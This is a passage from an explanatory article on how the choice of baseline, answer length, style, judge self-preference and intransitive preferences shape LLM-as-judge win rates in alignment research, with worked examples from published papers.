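Alpaca also had some of that success before it was trained with either method. The reward model gave the chosen answers an average score of −1.24 and Alpaca, with no further training, −1.18. PPO and RRHF both raised Alpaca's score to −1.03, so more than a quarter of RRHF's lead over the chosen answers existed before RRHF training. Training Alpaca to imitate the chosen answers lowered its score to −1.46. These scores are only a rough guide, because the reward model agreed with human labels on 68% of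 pairs and also supplied the training signal.

The near-tie with PPO is still a useful result, since RRHF is much simpler to run. But Yuan and colleagues stress that PPO is sensitive to its settings, and they took the settings they used from a recipe for a different model, GPT-J, so a better-tuned PPO might have won.

### The model before training

A starting model may be a raw language model, a model after supervised fine-tuning, or a finished assistant. How hard it is to beat depends on the training it has already had.

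*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a fine-tuned starting model as its baseline. Its method, MODPO, extends DPO to several goals, so that developers can choose how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness. The main competitor, MORLHF, uses reinforcement learning for the same goals. In the test with human preference data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared both methods' answers with the starting model's.

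MODPO and MORLHF were tested against the same baseline, so a reader can compare their win rates. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO offered a better trade-off between the two goals and took 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. But the comparison is indirect, so it doesn't measure how often MODPO's answers would beat MORLHF's. If the paper had reported win rates only for MODPO, a reader couldn't have used them to tell whether it had an advantage over MORLHF.

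The competitor's score can change the interpretation completely, as the results of Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate. Their method is a response to the weakness of chosen answers. Before each pass through the data, the model writes its own answer to every prompt, and the method discards any pair whose chosen answer gets a lower reward than the model's. They trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on a mixture of HH-RLHF answers and answers from the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4o then compared the trained models with that starting model:

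| Test set | Ordinary DPO | Filtered DPO | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% | 5.3 | 2.1 |

DPO without filtering already scored 89.1% on harmlessness, so filtering added only 5.3 points to reach Filtered DPO's 94.4%. This gain is smaller in points than the gain on helpfulness but larger in odds, because both harmlessness scores are close to 100%.

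A starting model can also be a strong baseline. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained models for long conversations, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. They scored their method and two competitors, DPO and REBEL, against this model. A 60% win rate over a tuned assistant may be harder to achieve than 90% over an untuned model.

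### One method, a raw model and a finished assistant

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, tested one method, SAMI, against both kinds of model. SAMI uses no human preference labels. A language model writes sets of principles, such as "be helpful", and the model in training answers each prompt under several of them. Training then strengthens the statistical link between each answer and the principles used to generate it.

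They applied SAMI to Mistral 7B, a raw language model, and compared the result with that model and with Mistral 7B Instruct, the developer's own assistant version. GPT-4 judged which answer followed the principles better, on 250 prompts of each type. After a correction for answer length, the win rates were:

| Prompts | Against the raw model | Against the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 66% | 54% |
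| Harmlessness | 77% | 57% |

The raw-model results show that SAMI improved Mistral 7B, but the SAMI-trained model's advantage over the instruct model is much smaller. With 250 prompts the margin of error is about 6 points, so the 54% win rate is consistent with no advantage, and the 57% exceeds parity by barely more than the margin. These results are too weak to support Fränken and colleagues' conclusion that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning. The judge also assessed adherence to the principles that SAMI had trained its model to follow, which favored that model over the general-purpose assistant.

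Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that the instruct model would beat the raw model about 62% of the time on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Ordinary instruction tuning could therefore account for most of the apparent improvement in the first column. SAMI's more distinctive achievement is reaching a similar level without preference labels or example answers.

Fränken and colleagues also explain why they kept the raw model as their main baseline. They write that comparing against it shows whether the model improved, but not how well aligned it has become. This is a good defence of starting-model baselines. If the claim is that training helped at all, the right baseline is the model before training, not another trained model. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca on their corrector's output, for example, both RLHF and DPO made it less helpful. Comparing only those two trained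 models would have shown which was better, but not that both had got worse.

To show that a new method is better than other methods, an evaluation should compare it with a competitor that starts from the same model and learns from the same data, so that only the method differs. A gain over the starting model is not enough, because it may come from the data or from extra training of any kind.

### Competitors that nobody tuned

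A trained competitor can also be a weak baseline if researchers train it badly. DPO's results depend strongly on its learning rate and on $\beta$, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes and concluded that developers need to tune DPO separately for each model, dataset and evaluation. If researchers tune their own method but reuse old settings for DPO, the win rate may reflect the difference in tuning effort.

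In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) reran DPO and seven related methods with equal tuning. Each method began from the same fine-tuned model, and the researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. One test still used dataset answers as its baseline. In it, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised 500 Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with the dataset's.

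The starting model won 35.6% of these comparisons. After tuning, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6%, too close together to rank. The eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. The original ASFT had no $\beta$, and adding and tuning this parameter had raised its win rate by 43.4 points. Any of the other methods would have looked like a large improvement over an under-tuned ASFT.

The researchers also closed most of the gap between DPO and a competing method, ORPO, by changing how they trained ORPO. ORPO normally combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage. Trained this way, it had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With a separate fine-tuning stage first, it reached 24.1%. On Arena-Hard, the same change cut its deficit to DPO from 9.1 points to 2.2.

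Some differences between methods remained. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four methods that learn from the difference between the two answers in a pair scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, while the four that treat each answer separately scored between 13.5 and 17.3. The similar scores on Reddit summaries may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since nearly every method beat the dataset's summaries nine times out of ten.

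*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) avoids baselines by measuring accuracy on school mathematics problems. Across 100 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the 19 alternatives to ordinary DPO was significantly better. This doesn't prove that the methods are equal, because each had only five runs, and ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

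Li used default settings instead of tuning each method, and SimPO came last, 11.5 points below DPO. This may be due to the settings, since Li lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO, while *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched values between 2.0 and 2.5, following earlier work. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, so even a controlled comparison at one model size may not predict the ranking at another.

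Using identical settings for every method doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best settings for one method may be poor for another. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared its starting model, DPO and a new method in all three pairings, with the same settings from an established DPO recipe. This isolates the effect of changing the training objective, but it doesn't tune each method separately. *Pre-DPO* found that its own method generally needed a larger $\beta$ than DPO. It therefore tuned the competitors too, trying seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, then testing four learning rates with the best two candidates for each.

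## How length and style relative to the baseline shift the result

Alignment training often makes a model's answers longer and more polished, and judges tend to prefer such answers. Because a judge compares two answers, the effect depends on how much they differ in length and polish. A baseline with short, plain answers gives an advantage to any method that produces longer ones, even if the content is no better.

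Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline of AlpacaEval 2.0, to answer in as much detail as possible, and it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. When they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, it won only 22.9% of the time. The odds of winning differ by a factor of six between the two prompts, with no training involved. Asking for more detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% that Mixtral 8x7B scored with no special instruction.

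### Longer answers after training

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured how much alignment training lengthened the answers of ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. Starting from a fine-tuned version, they trained two sizes of the model with DPO and PPO. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to AlignBench, 683 open-ended questions in Chinese, from 1 to 10.

| | Starting model | After DPO | After PPO |
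|---|---|---|---|
| 6B model, tokens per answer | 255 | 428 (+67%) | 237 (−7%) |
| 6B model, AlignBench score | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| 32B model, tokens per answer | 306 | 411 (+34%) | 380 (+24%) |
| 32B model, AlignBench score | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

The percentages follow from the token counts; the paper prints 32.6% and 22.9% for the larger model, which don't match.

Most answers grew longer even though Hou and colleagues had tried to prevent it. They balanced the reward model's training data so that, among pairs with a similar gap in length, people had preferred the longer answer as often as the shorter one. They warn that the extra length may explain part of the improvement in creative writing.

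Human evaluators compared the 32B PPO model with its starting model on 400 prompts. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, tied 55% and lost 15%, for a win rate of 57.5% with ties counted as half. Its win rate was 66% on creative writing and 51% on mathematics. Some of this advantage may come from length, since Hou and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers. But length can't explain every gain, because the 6B model's score rose more with PPO than with DPO even though PPO made its answers shorter. That drop in length contradicts the paper's statement that all the trained models wrote more.

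### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues designed the *length-controlled win rate* to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They add a term for length to the formula that already allows for the model's strength and the difficulty of the prompt:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x .$$

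Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of every prompt from the verdicts on all models together, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at 1.
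2. Keep those difficulties and, for each model separately, find the values of $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ that best predict the judge's verdicts.
3. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the model's chance of winning on each prompt.
4. Average these chances over all the prompts.

Each model is fitted separately, so adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. The corrected figure also keeps the usual properties of a win rate, including parity at 50%.

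As an illustration, suppose that a method is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$, but writes longer answers, and that $\phi_{m,b}=1$. On three prompts, the formula gives:

| Extra length, in standard deviations | Length term | Difficulty term | Chance of winning | Chance with length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 74% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 59% | 40% |
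| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 29% | 29% |
| **Average** | | | **54%** | **41%** |

The method appears to beat the baseline, but correcting for length puts it well behind. The last prompt contributes the same amount to the raw and corrected averages because its two answers are equally long.

On the real leaderboard, the correction greatly reduced the effect of asking GPT-4 Turbo for longer or shorter answers. Its win rate against itself now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some other models' scores changed substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote 1,140 characters per answer against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A DPO-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel, which wrote 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, eliminating nearly all of the 19-point gap between the two.

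The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena's human voters also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is only suggestive, since a test comparing the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07.

### When length is part of the quality

Dubois and colleagues assume that a model affects the verdict directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, and the correction removes the indirect effect. But an answer may be longer because it includes a step the user needs. The regression uses only the lengths, so it can't distinguish that step from padding and removes credit for both. For the same reason, a model that leaves out something important gains from the correction.

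Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, checked the length-controlled rate against human judgment. They gave GPT-4 Turbo three different instructions, and 25 people who work with language models compared the results with its ordinary answers:

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, raw | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, length-controlled |
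|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates are within about 5 points of the human win rates, while the length-controlled rates differ from the human rates by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. The results do show that human judges, like language-model judges, prefer fuller answers.

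The human judges compared the answers as written, while the length-controlled rate estimates what the verdict would be if the answers were equally long, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The raw rate is more useful to someone choosing between two chatbots as they are, and the length-controlled rate is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether training improved anything besides length.

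Length control also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every poor answer to a few characters and leave the good ones intact. The regression can then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, a raw win rate of 3.7% became a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. They reduced it to 12.2% by adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a program that gives the same answer to every prompt.

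### Averaging longer and shorter answers separately

The *length-balanced win rate* is a simpler correction that needs no regression. The evaluator calculates one win rate for prompts where the tested answer is longer than the reference output and another for prompts where it is shorter, then averages the two with equal weight.

Suppose a method writes the longer answer on 700 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and wins 60% of those, but wins only 30% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate, which weights the two groups equally, is 45%. Half of the balanced figure depends on just 105 prompts, so it is noisier than the raw one. The correction is also coarse, because an answer ten words longer than the reference output counts in the same group as one five hundred words longer.

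Dubois and colleagues compared the methods on three criteria. The middle column below gives the spread of a model's scores across the concise, ordinary and detailed instructions, relative to their average.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with instructions about length | Points gained by cutting poor answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
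| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

Length balancing does better than the raw win rate on the first two criteria, but it is very easy to game. Truncating the poor answers moves them all into the "shorter" group. The "longer" group then contains only good answers and still counts for half of the final score, however few answers it has.

### Matching the length of the reference output

Hu and colleagues change the reference output instead of correcting the score. In their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference outputs for each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The evaluator compares the tested answer with the reference output from the same range.

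The design rests on a theory of why length matters. Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

- **Desirability** is the chance that a judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and not on length.
- **Information mass** is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length.

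In a test of desirability, GPT-4 Turbo wrote biased, contradictory, illogical, rambling or toxic answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. All of these won far less than 50% of the time against its ordinary answers, while answers it wrote to be relevant or logical won more than 50%. Another condition repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so length alone doesn't raise it.

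To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning any other quality. The detailed answers had the most information and won most often, and the concise ones had the least and won least often. These experiments support the claim that both parts matter, but they don't establish that the two simply add together, as the theory assumes. Asking for detail may also have made answers more correct or better organised.

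Hu and colleagues then combined the two findings in a short prompt asking the model to be detailed, relevant and logical. The prompt raised Llama 3 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.3% to 56.5%, putting it ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. A short prompt can therefore produce a gain as large as those many alignment papers report.

On AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rates for the three sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers were all within 1.2 points of the human ones. But matching lengths also changes the strength of the baseline. The table gives each set of AdapAlpaca's reference outputs and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, which average 364 words:

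| Requested length in words | Average length in words | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The odds of winning are more than nine times as high for the 600–800 set as for the 0–200 set. A method that writes 210 words instead of 190 is therefore compared with much stronger references. This is fair if the judge prefers the longer references only for their length. If the longer references are better answers, AdapAlpaca penalises a method for writing at a length that allows a better answer. Methods that write at different lengths are also compared with different references, so their win rates no longer share a baseline.

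This affects the interpretation of Hu and colleagues' test of DPO. They compared the open Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which lengthened the average answer from about 190 words to about 275:

| Model | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | Rise in odds | AdapAlpaca, before and after DPO | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 2.4 times | 5.8% → 9.0% | 1.6 times |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 2.7 times | 8.1% → 13.2% | 1.7 times |
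| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 2.3 times | 10.9% → 17.9% | 1.8 times |

Matching the lengths removed between a third and nearly half of DPO's gain, measured as strength on the logistic curve. The gain fell by only about 1.5 percentage points, but that understates the change because the AlpacaEval scores are closer to 0%. Some of the loss may have occurred because the longer answers were compared with stronger references. DPO still improved all three models at matched length, so longer answers don't explain all of its gain.

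### Style and substance

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, but judges also respond to tone, formatting and fluency. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied these preferences on Arena-Hard, with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline. They had judges rate each pair of answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They also told each judge not to favour longer answers or answers that resembled its own style.

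Across four judges, the models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that likes an answer may rate it highly on several criteria at once. Ratings of style, completeness and correctness tended to rise and fall together.

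A further experiment gives more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of one model, a version of Llama 3 8B, and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized rudeness far more than factual error, but the sarcasm affected the whole answer, while the false version changed only one fact. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model that may have missed some of the errors. Compression also removed tips and code comments, which some users would want.

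Feuer and colleagues then asked whether a higher score from a judge comes with better results on tests that have known right answers. They combined existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into a collection called SOS-Bench, with about 152,000 questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three datasets and tested each model before and after DPO:

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
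|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Arena-Hard score rose in every case, more than doubling for two of the models, while knowledge fell for all of them. The changes in instruction following were all smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model. For UltraChat, an appendix lists a safety score of 46.8 after DPO, which would turn the small gain into a loss.

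A large gain on Arena-Hard is therefore poor evidence of a similar gain in knowledge, instruction following or safety. Feuer and colleagues go further, stating that judges' preferences don't correlate with these measures. But in their own comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Eight models are too few to tell a moderate correlation from none.

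They also changed parts of Arena-Hard's procedure one at a time. Replacing the baseline affected the results more than any other change, including replacing the questions with ones from non-technical internet forums.

### When the judge wrote the reference outputs

GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0, so a bias towards its own writing (*self-preference*) would lower every other model's win rate.

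Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate this justified preference from unjustified preference. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

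Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) give another possible explanation for this pattern in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge other answers to it, so it may choose its own bad answer by guessing. To control for this, they took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than the reference output, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and measured whether the judge was less likely to choose the replacement.

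These are some results on AlpacaEval's prompts, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was really better. The figure for the other model's answer is the second-to-last column minus the last.

| Judge | Chance of choosing another model's worse answer | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess for its own answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.0% | 49.8% | −0.2 |
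| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.7% | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.4% | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.6% | 43.5% | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model chose the worse answer half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. It was therefore choosing at random, although the result for its own answers alone would look like severe bias. Gemma, however, did favour its own answers.

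Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, but this share varied widely between judges. For Qwen2.5 32B, more than half of the measured bias remained, and within the Qwen family the remaining bias was larger in the bigger models. Benchmarks mostly use strong judges, so the control may explain less of their self-preference than the average suggests. Yet on two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it was its own than when it was another model's. The bias of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval could therefore be large, small or reversed.

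Suppose a judge's only error is to choose its own reference output in 10% of the cases where the tested answer is better. A method that is better on 40% of prompts then scores 36%, and one that is better on 80% scores 72%. The stronger method loses twice as many points, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. Their order stays the same as long as the bias affects both methods equally. The bias might affect them unequally if one method had trained on the judge's answers and learned to write like the judge.

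Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge but kept it as the baseline. If GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured its own answers, other models should have scored higher after the change. They did with Mistral Large as judge, but most scored lower with Claude 3 Opus. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and both Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. Self-preference was too weak to change the order of these models, whose scores were fairly far apart.

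*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. In a pairwise benchmark, the baseline should come from outside that family too. This may not remove the bias completely, because different developers train their models on much of the same text.

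## Why rankings change with the baseline

A benchmark that ranks methods by their win rates against one baseline implicitly assumes that if method A has a higher win rate than method B, then A is better than B. The judge never compares A with B, so the results can't show whether this is true. The assumption holds under the Bradley-Terry model, but judges' preferences don't always fit that model. When they don't, the same methods can rank differently against different baselines.

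### Three systems, three rankings

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, writing and factual prompts, and a flawless judge always picks the better of two answers. Three systems have different talents:

| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Factual | C | A | B |

A beats B on coding and factual prompts, which gives it a win rate of 67% over B. B beats C on coding and writing, also 67%, and C beats A on writing and factual prompts, again 67%. This is an *intransitive preference*, a cycle with no best system. The ranking depends entirely on the baseline, which scores 50% against itself:

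| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

With C as the baseline, B's win rate is 33 points higher than A's, although A beats B in two thirds of their head-to-head comparisons. More prompts of the same kinds would not resolve this disagreement, because the judge has made no mistakes.

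The premise can also fail without a cycle. Suppose A beats C on 70% of prompts, B beats C on 65%, and B beats A on 52%. All three results fit the order B, A, C, but a benchmark with C as its baseline would put A above B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two results against C imply that A beats B about 56% of the time.

The judge in these examples is consistent on every prompt, but a real judge may also prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's on the same prompt.

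### Measuring contradictions on single prompts

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions on AlpacaEval's prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of 20 models, from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4o, in every possible pairing, and repeated part of the study with a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge was given each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities.

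The hard measure is the share of prompts on which the three pairwise verdicts on a trio of models are inconsistent. It doesn't account for the strength of the preferences. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, the measure treats a 45% preference for A over C the same as a 0% preference.

Their soft measure captures the degree by using the Bradley-Terry model to predict each verdict from the other two. If $p_{AC}$ is the probability that the judge gives to A's answer over C's, the implied lead in strength is $s_{AC}=\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}$, and the prediction for A against B is

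$$\hat p_{AB}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{AC}-s_{BC})}}.$$

(The paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would reverse the prediction.) The soft measure is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities over the three pairs, which is zero when they match. For example, if the judge prefers A to B with 70% probability and B to C with 70% probability, the model predicts 84% for A over C. An observed 55% would not count as a contradiction on the hard measure, but it would raise the soft one.

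Xu, Ruis and colleagues chose four trios with different gaps between the models. The "strict" columns in the table give the hard measure without an allowance for ties.

| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo, hard | GPT-4 Turbo, strict | GPT-4 Turbo, soft | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hard | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (two large gaps) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 1.1% |
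| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (large, then small) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (small, then large) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2023 GPT-4 (all similar) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were most inconsistent when the models being compared had similar ability. The same pattern held across all possible trios of the 20 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on more than a fifth of prompts in all four trios, regardless of how much the models differed in ability.

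The difference between the hard and strict columns shows that most of these contradictions involve ties. The researchers counted any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted a set of results as inconsistent if, for example, A beat B but C tied with both. Consistent strengths can produce that result. If A has a 54% chance of beating B and a 52% chance of beating C, the Bradley-Terry model gives B a 48% chance of beating C, which makes one win and two ties. The hard measure therefore overstates how often the judge's preferences form a cycle. True cycles occurred on less than 3% of prompts in every trio, whereas a judge picking winners at random would produce them 25% of the time.

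GPT-3.5 Turbo's low strict figures don't show that it is a good judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that other biases, such as a preference for length, determined its verdicts once the effect of position had been averaged out. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but it would often be wrong.

### The part played by position bias

Position bias accounts for many of the contradictions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo judging the trio of similar models, all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap on only 217 of the 805 prompts. Those 217 prompts produced one contradiction, and the other 588 produced 67.

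Averaging both orders instead of choosing one at random reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest for similar models.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues conclude that the judge's own reasoning also causes contradictions, since some remain on prompts where order makes no difference. Only one prompt supports this argument for the trio of similar models, but a test of different instructions gives better evidence. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step before its verdict, the number of prompts unaffected by order rose from 217 to 301, but contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. Position bias alone can't explain that increase, because its effect weakened. A checklist of criteria for each prompt reduced contradictions only slightly, from 68 to 64.

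### From single prompts to a ranking

GPT-4 Turbo's win rates, averaged over all 805 prompts, contained no cycle among any three of the 20 models. When the researchers instead used one verdict per pair, in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen.

Smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained even with the more careful procedure. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The soft measure, applied to whole-benchmark win rates, averaged 0.0004, which corresponds to a discrepancy of two or three percentage points near a win rate of 50%.

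Discrepancies of that size can change the order of models with similar performance. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline and found that only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

These percentages may overstate the disagreement, because swapping two neighbouring models changes both of their ranks. If eight of 20 models change position, as few as four swaps could be responsible, and the two rankings would still have a Kendall's tau of .96. A change of baseline would rarely mislead someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one. But when researchers report that a new method has overtaken its nearest rival, they rely on a comparison that a change of baseline can reverse.

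### A tournament instead of a baseline

Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. They compared its ranking, and AlpacaEval's, with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. For 20 models, which form 190 pairs, Kendall's tau also gives the number of pairs in the wrong order:

| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
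|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | .814 | .632 | 35 |
| Tournament, raw | .854 | .684 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | .950 | .821 | 17 |
| Tournament, length-controlled | .964 | .863 | 13 |

The tournament corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. Length control had a large effect partly because the human ranking had itself been adjusted for style. Part of the tournament's smaller gain may come from collecting more verdicts and using both orders, rather than from removing the fixed baseline. The results support the tournament, but they don't show how much of the remaining error was due to intransitive preferences.

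To reduce the cost of a full tournament, the researchers also designed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which works like a binary search:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a rank.
2. Estimate the new model's strength from the result.
3. Compare it with the model closest to that strength among those it has not yet met, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

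On a leaderboard of 100 models, each new model would need to face seven opponents instead of 100. In tests without length control, SWIM's rankings matched the human ranking almost as well as the full tournament's did.

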